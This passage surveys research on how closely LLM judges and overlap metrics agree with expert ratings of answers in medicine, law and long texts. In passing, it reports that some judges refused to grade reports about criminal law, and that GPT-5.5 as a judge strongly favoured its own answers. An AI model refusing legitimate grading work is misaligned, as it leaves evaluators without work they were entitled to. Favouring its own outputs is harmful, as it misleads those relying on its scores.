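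Researchers can remove the limit by testing a score only where experts agree. In Hwang and colleagues' study, this raised an LLM-based score's agreement with experts from 51.6% to 62.4%. In a small trial by Xu and colleagues, GPT-3 as a judge matched unanimous experts on 62% of 13 physics pairs and 100% of 13 history pairs. But testing only where experts agree leaves out the close cases, which are the ones needed to choose between two good models.

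### Averaging several experts

Averaging experts' scores raises the limit because their individual quirks partly cancel out. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026) describes a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of one professor's grades was 0.58, where 0 means pure noise and 1 means equally qualified graders would give the same result. The average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96.

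A standard formula, which assumes that graders' errors are independent, predicts this gain. If one grader has reliability r, the average of k graders has

R = kr / (1 + (k - 1)r)

With r = 0.58 and k = 17, R is 0.96, as in the study. A perfect score can be expected to correlate with the grades no higher than the square root of R.

| Professors averaged | Reliability | Highest expected correlation |
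|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 17 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Most of the benefit of adding graders comes from the first few. As with panels of LLM judges, adding more doesn't remove the errors they share. If all 17 professors overrated long essays, a score that favoured length would seem more accurate than it is.

Pooling the attorneys' choices in *JudgmentBench* brought a similar improvement. A single attorney agreed with the majority of the others only 66.2% of the time, but the ranking from the pooled judgments had an average Spearman correlation of 0.908 with the intended order. Each task had about 17 judgments for each pair of quality levels.

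Averaging can also make an LLM judge look better than the experts. In *BenGER*, the judge's grades for German legal solutions correlated at 0.76 with the average of three reviewers' grades, while Nagl gives the reliability of a single reviewer as 0.63. These numbers are not comparable, because the first measures agreement with an average and the second measures agreement between individual reviewers. By the formula above, the average of three such reviewers has a reliability of 0.84, and a fourth reviewer should correlate with it at about √(0.63 × 0.84), or 0.73. The judge therefore agreed with the average about as well as a fourth reviewer would have.

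*What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, gives the same warning about its own results. Its two experts had a kappa of only 0.40 with each other on the quality that was hardest to judge, while both LLM judges reached at least 0.63 with the experts' average.

### Asking narrower questions

Experts can also agree more when they judge a smaller piece of text or a more specific quality. Bologna and colleagues had each physician rate some answers as a whole and others sentence by sentence. Kappa for correctness rose from 0.74 for whole answers to 0.90 for sentences, but kappa for relevance fell from 0.71 to 0.32. Agreement about whether the answer mentioned risks stayed low, at 0.24 for whole answers and 0.27 or 0.43 for sentences, depending on how the researchers combined the ratings.

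A physician can usually check a statement about a drug without reading the rest of the answer, but has to read the text around a sentence to judge whether it is relevant. To notice a missing warning, the physician has to work out what the answer should have included.

Lawyers show the same pattern. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) had lawyers assess 150 answers about contracts, first as a whole and then split into separate points. Splitting raised agreement on correctness from 77% to 88%, but on relevance only from 53% to 54%. Most of the answers were fully correct, which makes high agreement on correctness easier to reach.

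Across studies, agreement ranges from almost none to very high:

- In *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (2025), five experts rated answers about financial reports on broad qualities. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement with the same 0 and 1 points as kappa, was close to 0.
- In *LEXam* (2025), three legal experts with brief instructions marked 50 exam answers from 0 to 10. Their marks differed by 1.95 points on average, with a weighted kappa of 0.49.
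- In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), two lawyers checked answers against a list of the legal issues in each case and reached an alpha of 0.87.

The tasks differ too much for narrower questions to explain the whole range in agreement, but we would expect this order if specific criteria improve agreement.

Narrow criteria only help if they capture what makes one answer better. The attorneys in *JudgmentBench* also scored answers with detailed rubrics written by legal experts. The answer from the higher quality level scored higher in only 54.2% of pairs, counting ties as half. Even after averaging, the rubric ranking correlated at 0.15 with the intended order. The better and worse answers got the same points on about three quarters of the individual criteria. Scoring with a rubric took a median of 4.7 minutes, against 1.9 for a comparison. But part of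 the comparisons' advantage came from answer length, and Nagl points out that nobody had validated these rubrics against graded answers.

Whether experts rate whole answers or single sentences can change which answers score highest. When Bologna and colleagues' physicians rated whole answers, they gave those by other physicians only 0.78 for correctness, behind GPT-4 at 0.92 and Llama at 0.93. The physicians' answers had scored 0.99 when rated sentence by sentence. They were the shortest, averaging 106 tokens to GPT-4's 124 and Llama's 170, and the researchers suspect that the raters mistook brevity for a lack of knowledge. Expert judges could mark down a domain-tuned model for correctness in the same way if it has learned to answer briefly.

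## Which scores agree with expert ratings

LLM judges usually agree with experts more closely than BLEU, ROUGE or METEOR do on the same answers. Their lead varies widely and disappears on some sets of short or factual answers. The newest studies mostly leave out overlap metrics and test whether a judge agrees with experts as closely as experts agree with each other.

### Specialists on rare diseases

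Zhao, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, compared both kinds of score with specialists' ratings. A physician chose 25 common questions about complex lymphatic anomalies, a group of four rare diseases in which lymph vessels develop abnormally. Seven language models answered the questions. Three specialists rated every answer's accuracy from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written it. A single specialist's ratings had a reliability of 0.85.

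GPT-4's answers had the highest average rating, 4.77, so the researchers used them as the references for scoring the 150 answers from the other six models. The table shows the Spearman correlation of each score with the specialists' average rating.

| Score | With GPT-4's answer as reference | Without a reference |
|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.24 | – |
| ROUGE-L | 0.33 | – |
| BLEU | 0.36 | – |
| BERTScore | 0.41 | – |
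| DeepSeek-R1 14B as judge | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 3 27B as judge | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 32B as judge | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.76 | 0.69 |

The order of the first four rows is uncertain because, with 150 answers, a correlation of this size has a margin of error of about 0.15. The gap between those rows and the two GPT judges is too large to be due to chance.

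GPT-4 was comparing other models' answers with its own, which might have inflated its result. As a check, the last column shows the correlations without a reference. Both GPT judges still had a correlation of about 0.7 (the article's text gives 0.66 for both, slightly lower than its table). But GPT-4 could clearly answer these questions well, and judges do much better on questions they can answer. The weaker judges depended more on the reference. Without one, Gemma and Llama did about as well as BERTScore, and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than METEOR.

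GPT-4, the best judge, agreed with the three specialists less closely than a fourth specialist probably would. Its scores correlated with the specialists' average at 0.76. By the standard formula for averaging graders, that average has a reliability of about 0.95, so a fourth specialist should correlate with it at about √(0.85 × 0.95), or 0.90. GPT-4 gave high marks to some well-organised answers that were wrong about how a disease arises or whether it is inherited, and it marked down cautious wording that the specialists had accepted. GPT-4o was sometimes inconsistent. When the researchers had it grade the same answers 50 times, it gave one answer a 5, the specialists' score, in 52% of the runs and a 1 in 34%.

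The judges did better at ranking whole models.

| Model | Specialists | ROUGE-L | METEOR | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 3.53 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 3.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.43 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 3.60 |
| Qwen2 7B | 3.40 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 3.52 |
| Gemma 2 7B | 2.95 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 3.40 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.93 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 3.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 2.64 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 2.80 |

GPT-4o ordered all 15 pairs of models as the specialists did, and GPT-4 reversed only one. ROUGE-L agreed with the specialists on at least 11 pairs. METEOR agreed on nine, while guessing would get about seven or eight. Unlike ROUGE-L, METEOR ranked the specialists' last choice, DeepSeek-R1 8B, above their second choice, Mistral. Length is a likely reason, since METEOR gives most weight to recall, which longer answers tend to raise.

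The study covers 25 questions about one group of diseases, and the specialists rated only accuracy. An LLM judge that agrees with them on accuracy may agree less on completeness or tone.

### Where similarity metrics catch up

The judges' lead was less consistent in Yim and colleagues' medical collection. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen-VL answered patients' questions about skin problems and wounds in English and Chinese, as well as questions from MedDialog, a set of Chinese conversations with doctors. A third English set, LiveQA, contains 40 health questions with answers and ratings from a 2017 competition. For each set, the table gives the average of three correlations with the human ratings (Spearman's rho, Kendall's tau and Pearson's r). The BLEU column uses a variant designed for questions with several reference answers.

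| Questions | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | BLEU | BERTScore | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, English | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Wounds, English | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| LiveQA, English | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Skin, Chinese | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Wounds, Chinese | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
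| MedDialog, Chinese | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

On the English skin and wound questions, both judges had higher correlations with expert ratings than any similarity metric in the table. BERTScore's correlation was nearly as high as the judges' on LiveQA and higher on MedDialog, and ROUGE-2 tied with GPT-4o on the Chinese skin questions.

Yim and colleagues suggest that BERTScore did well in Chinese because the answers were short. For one skin question, the whole reference answer is that the patient should consider a plantar wart. An answer that shares those words probably gives the same diagnosis. ROUGE-2 may also have benefited because the program split Chinese text into single characters, and two neighbouring characters often form a whole word.

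The raters and their criteria also differed between the two languages. Practising doctors rated the English skin and wound answers for overall quality and could depart from the references. One non-practising person with Chinese medical training rated the Chinese answers for consistency with the references. Consistency is closer than overall quality to what a similarity metric measures, so the Chinese results are weaker evidence that BERTScore or ROUGE-2 can detect good medical advice.

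BERTScore looks much worse by pairwise accuracy in the same study. On LiveQA, it was right on 29% of pairs and GPT-4o on 65%, although their correlations were 0.41 and 0.39. The researchers counted two answers as tied if their scores differed by less than 0.05. BERTScore's values are so close together that this rule probably turned many correct orderings into ties. Reporting only one of these measures could therefore make BERTScore look either as good as a judge or nearly useless.

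### How pooling models can reverse a correlation

Some of the disagreement between scores appears only when answers from several models are combined, as with Xian and colleagues' 2,079 human-rated answers. The study used open-ended questions from ANTIQUE, factual questions from WikiEval, and ambiguous factual questions from ASQA, which have more than one right answer. The table gives Spearman correlations. A general prompt asked the GPT judge for an assessment, and a detailed prompt gave it finer instructions.

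| Question set | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | GPT judge, general prompt | GPT judge, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANTIQUE | -0.08 | -0.24 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| WikiEval | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| ASQA | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.55 |

ROUGE-L and BERTScore did slightly better than the judge on WikiEval, but were useless on ANTIQUE. On ASQA, checking whether an answer contained the expected short answers reached 0.41, about the same as the judge with a general prompt.

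The study labels the -0.24 for BERTScore on ANTIQUE an average, but the correlations within each model's answers ranged from -0.10 to 0.26, and an average can't lie outside that range. The -0.24 is probably the correlation over all the answers together. If so, BERTScore had little correlation with the ratings within each model's answers and tended to rank the models in the wrong order.

Answer length would explain this. BERTScore and ROUGE-L fell as answers got longer, while on ANTIQUE the human ratings rose. A model that writes longer answers would then get better human ratings and worse similarity scores. With the detailed prompt, pooling the models instead raised the judge's correlation, from between 0.55 and 0.84 within single models to 0.85 overall, so part of the overall correlation came from telling good models from bad ones. The judge's grades on ANTIQUE also rose more steeply with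 length than the human ratings did.

The questions were not specialist, and the annotators saw a reference answer next to each candidate, so the results don't measure agreement with specialists.

### Choosing the better answer without a rubric

LLM judges agree less with specialists when they are told only to pick the better answer. For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) recruited ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each group compared GPT-4o's and GPT-3.5's answers to 25 questions in its field. GPT-4, as the judge, agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%. The dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time, and the psychologists 72%.

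Members of the public agreed with the judge more often, 80% of the time in both fields. The researchers suspect this is because developers train models mostly on ordinary users' preferences. Telling GPT-4 to act as a dietitian or psychologist raised its agreement with the experts by four percentage points and lowered its agreement with the public by four. Each field had 25 pairs of answers, so four points is one pair, and the effect is uncertain.

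The written explanations are more informative than the percentages. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the user what condition they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often missed such problems and praised answers for following the instructions. It also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts worried that too much information would confuse or frighten a patient.

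Stronger models still do not reliably agree with experts. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), three newer judges repeated the specialists' comparisons with the tools' names hidden. Kendall's tau between each judge's rankings and the specialists' averaged 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and -0.20 for GPT-5.5, which strongly preferred its own answers. The judges generally agreed with the specialists about the best tool but not about the order of the others. They also reported larger differences between tools than the specialists did.

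GPT-4 and GPT-4o ranked the models in the rare-disease study far better than this. That was probably an easier task, because the six models ranged from fairly good to poor and the specialists rated only accuracy. Leading clinical tools are likely to be closer in quality, so small scoring errors can change their order.

### Marking one criterion at a time

HealthBench grades answers against specific criteria instead of asking which answer is better. Its 5,000 health conversations come with 48,562 criteria written by physicians, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), and GPT-4.1 decides whether an answer meets each one. HealthBench's developers compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with physicians' verdicts using macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts.

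Percent agreement would be misleading here because physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time. Its F1 would be 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro F1 would be only 0.43.

Borgohain and Mariathas report that GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written medical summaries, repeated the check on 3,000 of the marked answers and got 0.707. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B on the full set and got 0.698. Physicians compared with each other scored 0.672.

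A grader can agree with physicians more closely than they agree with each other without knowing more medicine. When two physicians are compared, the individual habits of both lower their agreement. When a physician is compared with a grader that stays close to typical medical opinion, only the physician's habits lower it.

The physicians' marks cover only 34 criteria that apply to many conversations, such as whether an answer refers an emergency correctly. In the data used by *Does the Citation Matter?*, 85% of the criteria each applied to only one conversation. HealthBench's own check therefore gives little evidence of how well the grader marks most criteria.

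Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) tested late-2026 judges on such specific criteria in *JHealthBench-L*. They adapted 79 HealthBench consultations to Japan, changing details such as emergency numbers, drugs and insurance rules. Two physicians marked a model's answer to each consultation, and a group that included other physicians settled their disagreements. The table shows a balanced F1 against the settled marks for 997 criteria.

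| Grader | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.851 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.850 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.847 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.795 |
| One physician compared with the other | 0.756 |

The last row uses a harder standard, which makes the judges look better than physicians. The two physicians agreed on 75.6% of the criteria. Where they disagreed, the settled mark had to match one of them. If the group kept the marks they agreed on, the physicians matched the settled marks on an average of 75.6% plus half of the remaining 24.4%, or about 88%. The best judges were probably about as accurate as one physician or slightly worse. This comparison favours the physicians because their marks helped determine the settled marks.

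Agreement is similar in law. In *LexRubric* (2026), three legal experts used a rubric to mark six models' answers to 50 tasks. The judge, Qwen 3.6 27B, agreed with them on 79% of the items, with a kappa of 0.59.

HealthBench's successor, HealthBench Professional, contains 525 cases based on clinicians' own questions. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), the benchmark keeps the physician-written rubrics but adjusts the scores for length. With a rubric alone, a long answer can gain points by mentioning many things.

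### A four-way decision at the Mayo Clinic

The highest agreement comes from *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026), which studied an assistant that answers patients' questions before and after surgery. The judge had only four possible verdicts, based on whether a question was within the assistant's scope and whether the assistant had handled it properly. Two physicians had independently classified each of the 1,285 real exchanges and settled any disagreements.

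The judge gave the same verdict as the physicians in 93.1% of cases. Always choosing the most common verdict, that the question was within scope and the answer was good, would have matched the physicians in 69% of cases. Kappa, which corrects for this imbalance, was 0.85. The assistant's overall accuracy was 71.1% according to the judge's verdicts and 72.2% according to the physicians'.

The judge's prompt contained excerpts from approved medical guidance, a sequence of decisions to follow, worked examples and rules for unclear cases. The researchers had refined these instructions on 132 invented questions before applying them to real patients' questions.

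In most disagreements, the judge was stricter than the physicians. It rejected 50 answers that they had accepted, half of them because they were incomplete or did not address the patient's exact question. It also accepted 35 (about 10%) of the 357 answers that the physicians considered wrong. In a clinic, the 35 accepted answers matter more than the 50 rejected ones, because people might not check an answer again after the judge accepts it.

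Both the assistant and the judge ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and used some of the same source material, so they could make the same mistakes. The study covers only one assistant in one health system, and it doesn't test whether the judge can rank competing models.

### Texts of several thousand words

Chen and colleagues' benchmark, LongJudgeBench, contains research reports, scientific surveys, stories and medical reviews. These texts average 9,250 tokens, far longer than the answers in the medical studies. The researchers tested eight judges with and without references and rubrics, for a total of 32 combinations. Accuracy against expert verdicts averaged 0.56. Only 12 combinations exceeded 0.60, and the best, Qwen3-Max with a reference, reached 0.67.

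A judge with an accuracy of 0.5 in this benchmark is not necessarily guessing. For most tasks, a verdict counts as right only if it matches the experts' preference exactly, including ties. A judge that gives equal scores to two reports the experts rated differently gets that pair wrong, so it can fall below 0.5 without ever preferring the worse report. The benchmark also counts a verdict as wrong if the prompt was too long for the judge or if the judge refused to grade a text, as some judges did with reports about criminal law. The averages therefore reflect these failures as well as poor judgment.

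Qwen3-Max, used as a judge, scored two flawed answers well above their human ratings. One user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The answer ran to about 12,000 tokens but dealt with the orientation in a few sentences. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, and the human score was 5.87. Another user asked about Streamable HTTP, a new communication method, but the answer mostly described a different streaming method. The judge did not detect the error and gave the answer 8.85, while the human score was 5.37.

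### The studies side by side

The rows of the next table use different measures, so the useful comparison is within a row. A dash means there is no figure.

| Study | What people judged | Measure | BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR | LLM judges | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Accuracy of answers on rare diseases | Spearman's rho | 0.24 to 0.36 | 0.51 to 0.76 with a reference, 0.18 to 0.70 without | 0.85 (reliability) |
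| Yim and colleagues, English | Quality of answers to patients | Average of three correlations | 0.06 to 0.26 | 0.37 to 0.43 | – |
| Yim and colleagues, Chinese | Consistency with references | Average of three correlations | 0.06 to 0.38 | 0.29 to 0.39 | – |
| Xian and colleagues, ANTIQUE | Answers to open questions | Spearman's rho | -0.08 | 0.83 to 0.85 | – |
| Xian and colleagues, WikiEval | Answers to factual questions | Spearman's rho | 0.56 | 0.49 to 0.51 | – |
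| Szymanski and colleagues | Better of two answers | Agreement | – | 60% to 68% | 72% to 75% |
| HealthBench | General medical criteria | Macro F1 | – | 0.70 to 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Hisada and colleagues | Criteria for single cases | Balanced F1 | – | 0.80 to 0.85 | 0.76 |
| *LexRubric* | Legal criteria | Kappa | – | 0.59 | – |
| Collaco and colleagues | One of four verdicts | Kappa | – | 0.85 | – |
| Chen and colleagues | Long reports and other texts | Accuracy | – | 0.39 to 0.67 | – |

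The table's entry for Yim and colleagues includes only the metrics and judges in the earlier table. Only three of the studies tested overlap metrics and judges on the same answers. In those studies, judges did clearly better than overlap metrics when the answers were open-ended and people rated their quality. The difference shrank or disappeared when answers were short, had definite content, or were rated for consistency with a reference.

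The last column matters because a judge can match experts and still be unreliable. *EvidenceAgentBench* describes a panel of LLM judges in MedHELM, a set of 121 medical tasks. On a reliability scale from 0 to 1, the panel agreed with clinicians at 0.47, and the clinicians agreed with each other at only 0.43. The panel was as good as another clinician, but neither would give a dependable grade for a single answer.

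### What a reference adds

A reference helps most when the judge lacks the knowledge or evidence to check an answer. Yim and colleagues removed the references one at a time. The table shows the average correlation with the doctors' overall ratings.

| Number of references | Skin, GPT-4o | Skin, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Wounds, GPT-4o | Wounds, Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
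| 1 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

On the skin questions, both judges without a reference agreed with expert ratings about as well as BLEU did, or less well. They had to rely on the patient's description and photographs, and may have had trouble interpreting the photographs. A single reference usually contains the diagnosis, which would explain why the first one helped so much. Further references did not consistently improve agreement on the skin questions, perhaps because the doctors' answers differed from each other, but each additional reference helped on the wound questions.

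The rare-disease study had no photographs, and its strongest judges gained much less from a reference. GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.73, while DeepSeek-R1's rose from 0.18 to 0.51. On Chen and colleagues' long texts, a reference raised average accuracy from 0.53 to 0.59. Most of that gain came from checking a final answer, where the average rose from 0.55 to 0.82.

### Rubrics and narrow criteria

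A narrow criterion gives the judge and the expert fewer considerations to weigh differently. Xian and colleagues' detailed prompt raised the judge's correlation on ASQA from 0.42 to 0.55. It made little difference on WikiEval or on ANTIQUE, where the general prompt already worked well.

LLM judges have difficulty with some criteria even when they score each one separately, so a good result on one criterion doesn't guarantee a good result on another. In Yim and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's correlation with dermatologists was 0.32 for factual accuracy but 0.23 for completeness. Collaco and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Williams and colleagues in which the best judge performed as well as clinicians on only four of 11 criteria.

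The rubric must also suit the question. Hisada and colleagues compared their Japanese rubrics with plain translations of the originals. On the criteria they had modified, 17.7% of the judge's verdicts differed between the two versions, compared with 7.3% when the judge regraded the same thing. The translated rubrics sometimes penalised advice that was correct in Japan. The two versions still ranked 18 models similarly (Kendall's tau of 0.82), so a developer looking only at the ranking could easily miss the faulty marks.

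### Length and the strength of the judge

The judges' accuracy depended on the nature of the question at least as much as on the length of the text. Chen and colleagues divided each dataset into four groups by length. Accuracy mostly fell with length for scientific surveys and for one set of research reports, but not for stories or medical reviews. Medical reviews, which the judges compared for insight, were hard at any length, with an average accuracy of 0.50.

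A shared preference for long answers does not explain how well GPT-4 agreed with the specialists on rare diseases. The correlation with answer length was only 0.17 for the specialists' ratings and 0.03 for GPT-4's grades.

A stronger judge helps most with broad questions. *InsightPro* (2026) asked three experts and several LLM judges to rate 72 research ideas on qualities such as novelty and importance. The experts' ratings correlated at 0.57 with each other, compared with 0.59 between GPT-6 Astra and the experts and 0.43 between the smaller Qwen 3.8 27B and the experts. GPT-6 Astra matched the experts' agreement with each other on every quality except soundness, where the experts also agreed least. These were research proposals, so the figures may not carry over to answers for patients. The same Qwen model, however, did as well as Claude Opus 5.5 on Hisada and colleagues' specific medical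 criteria, so a small model may be good enough once a physician has written down exactly what to look for.

More reasoning does not reliably replace a good rubric or reference. On the long texts, turning on Qwen3 32B's reasoning mode lowered its average accuracy from 0.58 to 0.53, although accuracy rose on stories and on one set of research reports.

Two judges that agree equally well with physicians can still give different scores. Gemma 4 and GPT-4.1 had nearly the same macro F1 on HealthBench's general criteria. But when *MeditronFO* used Gemma to grade another model's answers, Gemma gave a score on those criteria 6.4 points lower than the published score from GPT-4.1, and higher scores on the criteria for specific conversations. No single correction can remove both differences, so scores from the two graders don't belong in the same ranking.
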